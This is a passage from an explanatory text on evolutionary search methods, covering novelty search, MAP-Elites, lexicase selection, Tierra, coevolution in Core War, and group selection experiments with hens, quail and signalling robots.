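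That condition does not always hold. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could be different just by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Scoring closeness to the exit did no better, solving it in 2 of 100. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, also note that novelty search does badly when the range of possible behaviours is very large.

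Novelty search seems to work poorly for writing computer programs. *Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming* (Helmuth and Abdelhady, 2020) compared 21 ways of choosing parents on a set of programming problems. Novelty search had an average rank of 18.8, almost the same as the 18.9 for choosing parents at random. A program can give endless different wrong answers, and most of them are probably not steps towards a right one.

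The designer also has to define "different", and the definition can determine whether the search succeeds. In the original hard maze, Lehman and Stanley tried describing each robot only by its distance from the exit. The success rate dropped to 11 runs in 40, because robots in separate parts of the maze could count as identical. Recording 200 positions along a robot's route instead of only the last made no significant difference, and neither did rounding final positions to a fairly coarse grid. The description doesn't need to be precise, but it has to separate the stepping stones from the dead ends. With novelty search, the designer therefore needs to know less about the route than with incremental evolution, but still needs some knowledge of the problem.

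### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search has no reason to improve a behaviour once it has found it. Quality diversity algorithms combine the two aims by looking for many different kinds of candidate and for the best example of each. Mouret and Clune describe a simple one called MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each feature into ranges. Every combination of ranges forms a cell in a map. The program then works as follows:

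1. Generate some random candidates, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, keep only the best performer.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of the candidate in it.
3. Test the copy and find its cell. If the cell is empty, or the copy performs better than the occupant, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until time runs out.

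The walking robots from the first example show what difference this makes. Suppose the only feature is leg length, with three ranges, and the same four offspring are tested as before:

| Leg length | Best robot in generation 1 | Best robot after generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 cm | C, 1.4 m | C1, 1.7 m |
| 10 to 12 cm | A, 0.6 m | A, 0.6 m |
| Over 12 cm | B, 1.1 m | B1, 1.9 m |

Selecting the two highest scores discarded robot A at once. In the map, A survives because it only has to beat D, the other robot with medium legs, and it is as likely as the leaders to be picked as a parent. One of its offspring may have longer legs and outperform B1. Mouret and Clune call this "goal switching", and it lets a lineage progress despite a misleading score. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell.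 They describe the experiments in their own paper as preliminary.

The choice of features matters here as much as the definition of novelty does in novelty search. Two robots with the same leg length compete directly, even if one has a promising new way of balancing and the other is only faster for now. Adding balance as a feature would keep the faster robot from replacing the first, but each added feature multiplies the number of cells. With ten ranges per feature, two features give 100 cells and six give a million, and every cell needs its own tests. Some cells may stay empty because no such robot is physically possible.

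More recent systems use the same principle in other forms. In LOKI, robots compete within groups that have similar bodies, and some AI agents that rewrite their own code choose parents from an archive of earlier versions.

### Judging candidates one test at a time

Often the designer has a set of test cases, such as inputs for which a program should give known answers. Adding up the results produces a single score, but it hides which cases a candidate can handle. Lexicase selection, the method that did so well on the 22 small tasks described earlier, keeps the cases separate. The following candidates show the difference, with higher scores being better:

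| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total | Chance of selection by total | Chance under lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 28 | 100% | 0% |
| Specialist X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 50% |
| Specialist Y | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0% | 50% |

Lexicase selection considers the cases in random order and keeps only the best candidates on each. Only specialist X remains if case 1 or 2 comes first, and only specialist Y remains if case 3 or 4 does. The generalist is never the best on any case, so it never becomes a parent. If each specialist has discovered half of the solution, discarding them in favour of a candidate that is mediocre on every case may be a mistake.

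The usual alternative, tournament selection, picks a few candidates at random and makes the one with the best total a parent. With seven candidates per tournament, a parent comes from the worse half of the population only if all seven do, which has a probability of (1/2)^7, or about 0.8 per cent. Helmuth and colleagues measured a higher rate, 3.3 per cent, because many programs had tied totals. The rate under lexicase selection was 7.9 per cent. On most of their problems, lexicase selection almost always chose a parent using at most a third of the cases, so a program could fail badly on the rest and still be chosen.

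How the specialists' skills end up in one program is less clear. A complete solution has to pass every case, so it cannot be a specialist. Combining X and Y might produce a program that scores 10 on everything, or one that does not run because the two halves are incompatible. Helmuth and colleagues leave this as an open question and suggest designing ways of recombining programs with specialists in mind. Lexicase selection can at least favour a partial combination once it exists. If a candidate scoring (10, 10, 10, 0) joined the three above, it would become the parent two-thirds of the time, Y one-third, and X never.

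*General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) compared the methods on 29 exercises from introductory programming courses. Each method was run 100 times per exercise, with 1,000 programs per population and up to 300 generations. A run succeeded only if its program also passed a set of cases that were not used in selection. Lexicase selection solved 22 exercises at least once, and tournament selection solved 13. The table gives some of the results.

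| Exercise | Successes with tournaments | Successes with lexicase |
|---|---|---|
| Print the lengths of a list of words in reverse order | 7 | 66 |
| Replace spaces with line breaks and count the other characters | 8 | 51 |
| Replace negative numbers with zero | 10 | 45 |
| Find the smallest of four numbers | 75 | 81 |
| Average a list of numbers | 14 | 16 |
| Translate a sentence into pig Latin | 0 | 0 |

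The advantage was large on some exercises and negligible on others. Lexicase selection also could not make up for uninformative cases. In one exercise, the task was to determine whether one word contained all the letters of another, and each case was scored only as right or wrong. Lexicase selection produced 14 programs that passed every training case, but all of them failed on new ones. The collection has remained influential. *The 2025 ACM GECCO Impact Award* (Helmuth and Spector, 2026) looks back on it after it won a prize from a leading conference on evolutionary computation.

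In Helmuth and Abdelhady's later comparison of 21 methods, versions of lexicase selection took the first ten places. Ordinary lexicase had an average rank of 6.2, compared with 15.2 for tournament selection. The top version, with an average rank of 2.2, tests each generation on a small random sample of the cases. The researchers attribute its success to the time saved, which lets the search run for more generations.

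Basic lexicase selection works less well when scores vary continuously, because one candidate is nearly always slightly better than the rest on the first case. A variant, epsilon-lexicase, also keeps candidates whose scores are within a margin, ε, of the best. The margin can completely change which candidates reproduce. With ε set to 3 in the example above, the generalist becomes the parent every time, because it survives every case while each specialist drops out on the other's cases.

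In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) question whether lexicase selection is still worth its extra computing time. They compared epsilon-lexicase with tournament selection on seven problems that required finding a formula to fit a dataset. Tournaments did clearly worse on some of the problems when every generation used all the training cases. With only a tenth of the cases per generation, the two methods performed about equally well, and tournaments were much faster. All the searches ran for the same number of generations, so the improvement did not come from extra time.

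Scoring candidates on a random sample of cases can give specialists some of the opportunities that lexicase selection gives them. Suppose all three candidates in the first table enter a tournament scored on two randomly chosen cases. One time in three, both cases suit the same specialist, which wins by 20 to 14. In the experiments, sampling made populations under tournament selection much more varied. But on one artificial problem with only five variables, all of them relevant, both methods did better with the full set of cases.

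Geiger and colleagues tested formulas rather than general programs, so their result does not overturn the earlier rankings. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) adds that lexicase selection depends on "hidden" settings, including population size and the number of generations. A population has to be large enough to hold a specialist for each part of the problem until the search finds a way to combine them.

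## What evolves when survival or rivals, not a score, decide who reproduces?

Novelty search, MAP-Elites and lexicase selection all depend on a program that compares candidates and picks the parents. Worlds whose inhabitants copy themselves, like the one Lalejini and colleagues built, have no such program, so the rules of the world determine which traits correlate with reproduction.

### Parasites in Tierra

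Thomas Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a world of this kind called Tierra, a block of computer memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each run starts with one program of 80 instructions, which Ray wrote and which can only copy itself. Random errors then change bits in the memory, and the programs compete for processor time and memory.

Two rules distribute these resources. The "reaper" deletes programs once the memory is about 80 per cent full, starting from the front of a queue. Newborn programs join at the back and move forward when they make errors, so old and faulty programs tend to die first. The "slicer" gives each program a turn on the processor, and Ray could make the length of the turn proportional to the program's size, n, raised to a power, p. If copying one instruction takes about c steps, then:

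copies per turn ∝ n^p / (c × n) = n^(p − 1) / c

With p = 0, all turns are equally long, and a program half as long copies itself twice as often. With p = 1, size makes no difference. With p = 2, a program twice as long copies itself twice as often. A lower c helps under every setting.

As this arithmetic implies, programs shrank when the slicer favoured small ones, in one case to 22 instructions, and c fell from about 10 to 6. When it favoured large ones, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Changing one number in the operating system therefore had much the same effect as scoring programs by size.

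The parasites are harder to predict from the rules. A Tierra program finds its own beginning and end by searching for markers, which are patterns of four instructions. In the first program, changing one bit turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end. The mutant measures itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring lack the copying routine. They can still reproduce, because Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. When one of the offspring calls the missing routine, the computer searches nearby memory and finds a neighbouring program's copy.

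These parasites copy themselves quickly because they are short, but they need hosts nearby. In one series of runs, 79-instruction hosts evolved that resisted the parasites, and then 51-instruction parasites evolved that got around the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" evolved next. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it picked up the hyper-parasite's location and size in place of its own, so from then on it copied the hyper-parasite instead of itself. The parasites died out. Later programs could copy themselves only beside similar programs, and 27-instruction cheats invaded these groups.

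Ray also tested whether parasites change which hosts survive. He turned off mutation and let hosts of 20 different sizes compete. Only the eight smallest sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite's. The slicer and reaper were the same in both runs, so the difference came from adding the parasite.

The arms race between hosts and parasites in Tierra required less evolution than it seems to. In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, Channon and Damper (2000) worked through Ray's code and found that changing one bit produces a parasite, and changing another produces a host that is both immune and hyper-parasitic. They attribute these results to the way Ray designed Tierra to search for markers. They add that Tierra had stopped producing new kinds of behaviour.

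### A world with food inland

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes a much larger world with no score. Aaron Walsman of Harvard's Kempner Institute, who led the study, says in the institute's article *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

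The world is a grid of land and water. Agents need water, energy and biomass, and every action uses some water and energy. An agent can reproduce only when it has enough spare biomass to build an offspring. The total biomass never changes, and an agent that dies leaves its share in its cell. Agents can attack the cells in front of them and eat what their victims leave. A neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory controls each agent, and each offspring inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's network.

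All agents could sense their own condition and the resources in their cell. Some also had a compass, and others had a compass and a view of the 7-by-7 patch of cells around them. The grids ranged from 64 by 64 cells to 1,024 by 1,024, and the largest held more than 60,000 agents. Most runs lasted 2 million steps.

In the first experiment, the world consisted of sea and a beach. Agents that strayed onto the beach often failed to find their way back and died. Their biomass stayed on land, so the sea could feed fewer and fewer agents. In one run without compasses, the population died out after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run with compasses, after about 150,000 steps some agents began to walk inland, eat and return to the water, and they had cleared the beach by step 200,000. The researchers call this behaviour "mining" and count it as present when the free biomass on land falls at least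 10 per cent below its peak.

Trips inland became worthwhile because earlier agents had died there and left food behind, though no rule rewarded these trips. The table shows how often mining evolved in four runs per condition.

| Grid | Starting population | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
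| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four runs is a small sample, so Bejjani and colleagues added 192 runs on two of the grids. Populations with a compass evolved mining at about 35 times the rate of those without one (plausible range 14 to 89). Populations on the 512-cell-wide grid evolved it at about six times the rate of those on the 128-cell-wide grid, and died out at one twenty-fifth the rate. The starting number of agents hardly mattered. On the 256-cell-wide grid, populations that started with 128 agents and those that started with 8,192 reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps.

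The researchers also tested whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones by dividing the same total area into 4 large, 16 medium or 64 small worlds. Mining evolved in all 4 large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but unreliably in the small ones, where many populations died out. A large world therefore doesn't behave like the average of separate small ones, but it may still behave like many small ones joined together. Suppose mining has a 25 per cent chance of arising in a small world. A large world has the area of 16 small ones, so the chance that mining arises somewhere in it is 1 − 0.75^16, or 99 per cent, and the miners' descendants can then spread. Walsman gives a related reason, that a larger population is less likely to die out early and has more time to recover.

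Mining may also be simpler than it looks. When agents had a compass, mining evolved in all four runs on both the island and isthmus maps, but in only three runs on the map with a channel and two on the map with a lake. The researchers suggest that agents on the island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while no such simple rule works on the other two maps.

Sight changed behaviour in an all-ocean world. On the 512-cell-wide grid, populations that could see averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind populations, which had only a compass. Sighted agents spent 26 per cent of their actions moving, compared with 42 per cent for blind agents, and a larger share eating. They attacked a third as often but killed 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38. But the kill rate is a poor measure of skill. On the 128-cell-wide grid it was slightly higher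 for the blind agents, which sometimes gathered in dense clusters where an attack was almost certain to hit.

### Rivals as a moving criterion

In Tierra and the Kempner world, the inhabitants changed what it took to survive. Coevolution can also be part of a search with a written score, if the score depends on opponents that are themselves evolving. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, along with the neural circuits that moved them. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ were their final distances from the cube, the first creature's score was:

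f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) / (d₁ + d₂)

A creature that finished 1 unit from the cube scored 1.5 if its rival finished 3 units away, but 0.67 if its rival finished half a unit away. The behaviour needed for a high score therefore changed with the rivals, even though the formula stayed the same.

In most runs, Sims evolved two species and tested each creature against the best member of the other species from the previous generation. Some creatures crawled or rolled to the cube, and others fell on it. Once both species could reach it, some creatures evolved to push the rival away, cover the cube, or bat it aside and catch it with a second arm. In some runs the lead changed many times. But most creatures behaved the same way whatever the opponent did, and only a few used their light sensors to follow the cube. Sims suspected that creatures would adapt more to their opponents if they had to beat many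 species instead of one.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and the company Sakana AI, tested a similar idea in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a memory of 8,000 cells. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. At each moment the surviving warriors share the available points equally, so if two warriors fight for 2 points and one crashes halfway through, the other scores 1.5. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the altered copies of warriors, and MAP-Elites kept different kinds of warrior in the population.

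The researchers first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average, so selection against one fixed opponent had mostly produced specialists.

They then ran 96 searches in which the opponents accumulated. Each search began with a different human warrior, and in each round the new warrior had to beat either the latest winner or a longer history of winners, depending on the version. To check whether the winners could beat only their predecessors, the researchers tested them on 317 human warriors that the searches had not used as opponents. The share that the winners beat or tied with rose over the rounds in every version. One evolved warrior, which the researchers chose as a strong example, beat 80 per cent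 of the human warriors outright.

Competition with a growing set of rivals therefore produced more general ability, at least as measured against human designs. The language model's existing knowledge cannot explain much of this, since a warrior it wrote without any selection beat only 1.7 per cent of the human ones on average. The winners of the 96 searches also performed more and more alike against the same opponents, while their code remained as varied as before. This convergence in performance was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many runs.

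### Cycles, lost gradients and relative progress

If warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, selection for beating the latest winner can cycle through the three without any overall improvement. Kumar and colleagues counted such triplets among their winners and found 77 per cent fewer when each warrior faced up to ten earlier winners instead of one. General ability rose even with a single opponent, so warriors can improve despite some cycling.

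Testing against an archive of past opponents may hinder coevolution, however. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes a 1998 experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predator and prey robots. They found that the populations could cycle between strategies, and that testing robots against their opponents' ancestors reduced the cycling. But as the ancestors accumulate, selection increasingly favours beating them rather than the current opponents.

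A search can also stall when one side always wins. In Nolfi and Floreano's experiment, a predator scored 1 for catching the prey and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the reverse. If every predator catches every prey, scores no longer differ within either population, so both drift. A score for the margin of defeat, such as Sims's, can still distinguish a narrow loss from a heavy one. Older, weaker opponents from an archive can also give the losing side a chance to win. Neither remedy is certain to work. In one of Sims's runs, one species evolved a way to control the cube early in the run, and the other never evolved an effective challenge.

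The third problem is that scores against rivals measure only relative progress. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) distinguishes a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. Sims's two scores always average 1, whether both creatures improve or both get worse. A predator's score may also rise simply because its prey have got worse.

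Tests across generations can separate these cases. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), populations of 80 predator and 80 prey robots evolved for 150,000 generations, and their scores against each other stayed fairly stable. The researchers then tested robots from every 10,000th generation against opponents from earlier and later generations. Later robots generally did better than earlier ones, even against opponents from future generations. This was real progress because selection could not have fitted the robots to opponents that had not yet evolved.

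But all of those opponents came from the same evolutionary history, so the robots could still have shared a weakness that no opponent exploited. A fixed outside test, such as the 317 human warriors, can reveal such weaknesses. The test must not be used for selection, or it becomes an ordinary fitness function that candidates can overfit. An outside check is needed just as much when the opponent is an evaluator that evolves with the agents it judges.

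### Do such worlds avoid the designer's bias?

Ray argued that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms in a world like Tierra develop ways of exploiting each other that no designer would think of rewarding. Channon and Damper agree that a written criterion can select only for what it specifies. They cite researchers who tried and failed to evolve schooling in simulated fish, and who concluded that writing a formula for schooling can be at least as hard as designing the controller by hand. For abilities like schooling, it may be easier to build a world where the ability helps organisms survive than to write a score that rewards it.

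The opposing argument is that the rules of a world are also a selection criterion. Channon and Damper accept part of this argument. They call Tierra's deletion of old programs "a degree of artificial selection" and describe energy in PolyWorld, another artificial world, as an implicit fitness function. Tierra's slicer, which divides processor time among programs, also supports the argument. According to *Complex Structures*, a page on Ray's website, equal shares of processor time strongly favour smaller programs, so a designer who chose equal shares out of fairness would unintentionally select for small size.

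The Kempner experiments also support this. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from each attack, attacks became rarer and less deadly, and the population grew. Changing how much of the ground held biomass at the start changed how often mining evolved and how often populations died out. The designer's choices still shaped the result, but finding out how took many full runs, whereas with a written score the designer can at least read what is rewarded.

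Designers of a world without a score don't have to describe an ability, but they still choose the pressures that produce it. The researchers didn't have to define a trip inland, but they did decide that biomass stays where it falls while water flows downhill. Designers' preferences can also influence the results when they choose which worlds to keep. Sims tried several ways of pairing opponents and preferred the one that gave the results he judged most "interesting".

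Even without a score, the genotype limits what can evolve. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) evolved agents in a simulated chemical medium with no fitness function. The agents kept evolving, but their complexity reached a ceiling, and letting them alter their surroundings by secreting chemicals did not raise it. Complexity began to increase only after Sharma replaced the genotype with one that describes an agent indirectly, through a small network, and grouped similar agents into species to protect new designs. This grouping affects which agents compete with each other, so the designer still influenced which ones survived.

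## Does it matter whether individuals or groups are selected?

A designer who has decided what to reward must also decide whether to score individuals or groups. The animal breeder William Muir faced this choice in 1982, when he began breeding egg-laying hens for life in shared cages. Hens in such cages peck each other, sometimes fatally, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the harm. A hen that bullies her cage-mates may lay more eggs as a result, so breeding from the best layers could spread bullying. Muir instead housed hens with the same father together and bred from either the whole group or none of it, as he describes in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996).

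| Annual figures for the selected hens | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate of 0.52 eggs a day, a hen that lived 348 days would have laid 181 eggs. Survival improved mainly in the first three generations. By generation 6, the death rate in shared cages matched the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens that lived alone. But because the unselected hens lived alone, the comparison doesn't rule out that better conditions in the shared cages contributed to the improvement.

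The gains from selecting whole cages of hens are better documented than the harm from selecting single hens. In a popular version of the story, Muir also bred a second line from the most productive hen in each cage. The introduction to ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, says that this line became so aggressive that only three of the nine hens in one cage survived. In the interview itself, however, Muir says that breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, also mention a direct comparison of the two methods from the same starting population. But Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, list only three stocks: the group-selected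 hens, the unselected line they came from, and a commercial strain.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a behaviour that helps others at a cost to the helper will spread. The condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is:

r × b > c

Here c is the reproduction the helper gives up, and b is the extra reproduction the recipients gain. Relatedness, r, measures how much more genetically similar the helper and recipients are than random members of the population. It is 1 between clones, about 0.25 between half-sisters, and 0 between randomly chosen individuals.

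For example, suppose a robot can keep a piece of food worth 1 point or give it away so that others gain 4 points in total, and that points determine reproduction. With r = 0.5, giving spreads because 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 point given up. With r = 0.1, keeping spreads because 0.1 × 4 is only 0.4. With r = 0.25, the two amounts are equal and selection favours neither.

The same reasoning applies to harm, and to the selection of whole groups. Suppose a gene makes a hen lay 5 more eggs but costs each of her 11 cage-mates 1 egg. By the Price equation, the gene spreads if carriers tend to do better on whatever the breeder selects. The average advantage of carrying it is:

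when the breeder selects hens: 5 − 11 × r

when the breeder selects cages by their average output: (5 − 11) × (1 + 11 × r) / 12

In the first formula, a carrier with related cage-mates loses eggs because some of those cage-mates also carry the gene. In the second, the first bracket is the gene's total effect on the cage, and the rest measures how much carriers are concentrated in the same cages.

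| Cage-mates | Advantage when selecting hens | Advantage when selecting cages |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | +5 | −0.5 |
| Half-sisters | +2.25 | −1.9 |
| Clones | −6 | −6 |

A positive number means the harmful gene spreads. Selecting cages works against the gene at any level of relatedness, but only weakly when the hens are unrelated. Muir points out in the interview that among clones, selecting the best hen is the same as selecting the best cage.

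Muir and colleagues tested the effect of relatedness on Japanese quail, which also fight and sometimes eat each other. They selected for weight at 43 days in two lines, using the same statistical method, and counted a bird that died early as weighing zero. In one line, each cage held 16 birds with the same father, while in the other, all the birds in a cage had different fathers. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones. The method used relatives' weights to estimate each bird's genetic value, so when relatives shared a cage, the estimate also reflected how well the cage did.

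The quail data also show why selection that takes account of the group can work so fast. The researchers estimated that the variance of the genes' effects on a bird's own weight was 24.6, and the variance of their effects on each cage-mate's weight was 1.04, with a covariance of −1.2. Each bird has 15 cage-mates, so the variance of its genes' total effect on the cage is:

24.6 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6

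This is nine times the variance of the direct effects and exceeds the variance in the birds' weights, which the same estimates put at about 165 when cage-mates are unrelated. In the usual breeder's equation, heritability cannot exceed 1, so offspring cannot improve by more than their selected parents' advantage. Muir reports that the hens exceeded this limit in the first few generations, which was possible because the equation leaves out effects on cage-mates.

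### Testing the rule with robots

Biologists can rarely measure b and c in living animals, so *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) used simulated robots, for which the researchers could set both. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. A neural network with 33 connections steered each robot and determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or split it equally among the other seven. The researchers varied r by filling groups with different proportions of clones. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times for 500 generations.

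Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and nearly disappeared whenever r was smaller. When r equaled c/b, robots shared about half the items on average, as they had at the start. Populations in these runs also differed much more from each other, as expected if sharing changed only by drift.

The rule made correct predictions even though the robots violated some of its usual assumptions. One is that mutations have small effects, but in one set of tests about 40 per cent of single mutations changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter. The experiment did preserve the assumption that costs and benefits add up, because a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared theirs. In nature, the value of help often depends on what others are doing, which makes b and c hard to determine. According to Birch and Okasha (2015), biologists still disagree about the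 standing of Hamilton's theory.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports the same contrast in a second robot experiment. Helping became common among robots whose partners were clones. Robots with unrelated partners helped less often than they would have by chance, which means they actively avoided helping.

### Honest and misleading lights

Communication is harder to evolve than sharing, because a signal is useful only if others respond to it in the right way. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, studied how communication evolves in colonies of ten simulated robots. Each colony searched a three-metre square arena that contained a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was on the coloured paper around them.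 A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost a point for every twentieth at the poison.

Each robot could also turn on a blue light, visible to the others, without penalty. Signalling near food could still put a robot at a disadvantage, because only eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away. The robots began with random neural networks, so the blue light had no meaning at first.

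The researchers compared four treatments, combining two types of colony with two types of selection. Colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots. Selection favoured either the best 200 of the 1,000 robots or all 200 robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. The researchers ran each treatment 20 times for 500 generations and repeated it with the blue lights disabled.

| Colony members | Unit selected | Signals that evolved | Effect of working lights on colony performance |
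|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | Honest | Better |
| Clones | Single robots | Honest | Better |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Honest | Better |
| Unrelated | Single robots | Misleading | Worse |

Honest signalling took two forms among clones selected by colony. In 12 runs, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Marking the food worked better, averaging a score of 260 compared with 197 for marking the poison. Even so, no colony switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have disrupted the existing system.

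The other two honest treatments produced the same two systems, but with weaker poison signals. Clones selected by colony lit up 82 per cent of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18 per cent for clones selected individually and 24 per cent for unrelated robots selected by colony. The weaker systems were easier to abandon, and three populations of individually selected clones and one of unrelated robots selected by colony switched from marking poison to marking food.

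Unrelated robots selected individually tended to light up when they were far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved first. Early robots flashed at random, and once many had gathered at the food, the area around it was bluer than the rest of the arena, so following blue light was a good way to find food. Robots that lit up elsewhere could then draw their rivals away, and the colony did worse than it would have without lights.

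The runs without lights show that selecting groups also has a drawback. Clones selected by colony again performed best, but unrelated robots selected by colony performed worst, below both treatments that selected single robots. The researchers attribute the differences to how efficiently each treatment selects. A good colony of unrelated robots can include poor foragers, which reproduce along with the rest. If ten unrelated robots perform independently, colony averages vary only about a third (1/√10) as much as individual scores, so choosing the best colonies favours individual skill less strongly.

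### Why competing robots kept signalling

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots selected singly. They measured how much the blue light revealed about the location of the food. To do so, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by brightness and recorded how often the food lay in each. If p₁ to p₄ are these proportions, then:

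information = 1 − H / H_max, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

H measures uncertainty, and H_max is the value of H when all four proportions are equal. The index is 0 if the light gives no information about the food and 1 if it predicts the food perfectly.

When the researchers forced robots to flash at random, the information rose as more robots gathered at the food. When flashing could evolve, the information index rose to 0.12 by generation 16, the value it would have if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time. Robots then began to flash less, especially near the food, and the information dropped sharply over the next 30 generations.

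After 500 generations, robots were still slightly attracted to blue light, and some still flashed at the food. The researchers explain that a flash at the food harms the robot that makes it only if rivals respond. As the light became less informative, rivals responded less, so selection against flashing weakened. Eventually, selection was only strong enough to offset the new flashing that mutation kept introducing. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never flashed near the food, while 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time.

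The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. The link between the robots' response to blue light and the strength of selection against flashing was statistically significant in only 11 of 20 populations. When the researchers reduced mutation and recombination a hundredfold halfway through a run, flashing near the food dropped by a third, as the explanation predicts, but the light remained just as informative. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, so even a lower rate of flashing revealed the food's position.

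### Better individuals, worse groups

The clones in these experiments did their tasks together, so selection could act on how they affected one another. In *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead selected agents that were alone, and only then put clones of them together. An earlier paper on the simulation, *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024), describes the setup. Each agent had six sensors and a neural network with 82 adjustable connections, and was scored on how much pheromone, a chemical signal like those ants use, it collected in 1,000 steps. Every ten generations, the researchers put 1,024 copies of the best agent in one space and let them all release and collect pheromone. The results of these group tests did not affect selection.

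In the run described in most detail, single agents had learned by generation 500 to go straight to the strongest pheromone and stay there. Their clones settled into stationary clusters, and the groups collected more pheromone than at any other stage. Single agents changed little after that, but after generation 1,000 the clusters of clones became slightly larger and kept moving, and the average amount collected fell back to roughly its level at generation 100. Across ten runs, agents with similarly high individual scores formed groups that performed very differently.

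The 2026 paper attributes the decline to weaker coupling between the agents' sensors and motors, meaning that their movements depended less on what they sensed. The researchers measured this coupling by mutual information, which is how much knowing the sensor readings reduces uncertainty about the motor outputs. However, the results reported in 2024 fit this explanation poorly. Groups did best when coupling was lowest, and in later generations weaker coupling tended to go with better group performance. The correlation averaged −0.41 over the ten runs.

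The 2024 paper also suggests drift, a more plausible explanation. Random changes may affect how an agent moves in a crowd without changing its individual score. Drift explains why the groups' performance could change after individual scores had levelled off, but not why it declined. The researchers suggest that networks may tend to drift towards roaming.

Although the agents in each group were clones, their relatedness could not preserve cooperation because each agent was tested alone during selection. In the harmful gene example, testing a hen alone would count her 5 extra eggs but not the 11 lost by her cage-mates. Muir says in the interview that egg companies made this mistake when they moved hens to single cages for testing, and that they made little progress as a result.

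### From robots to teams of AI agents

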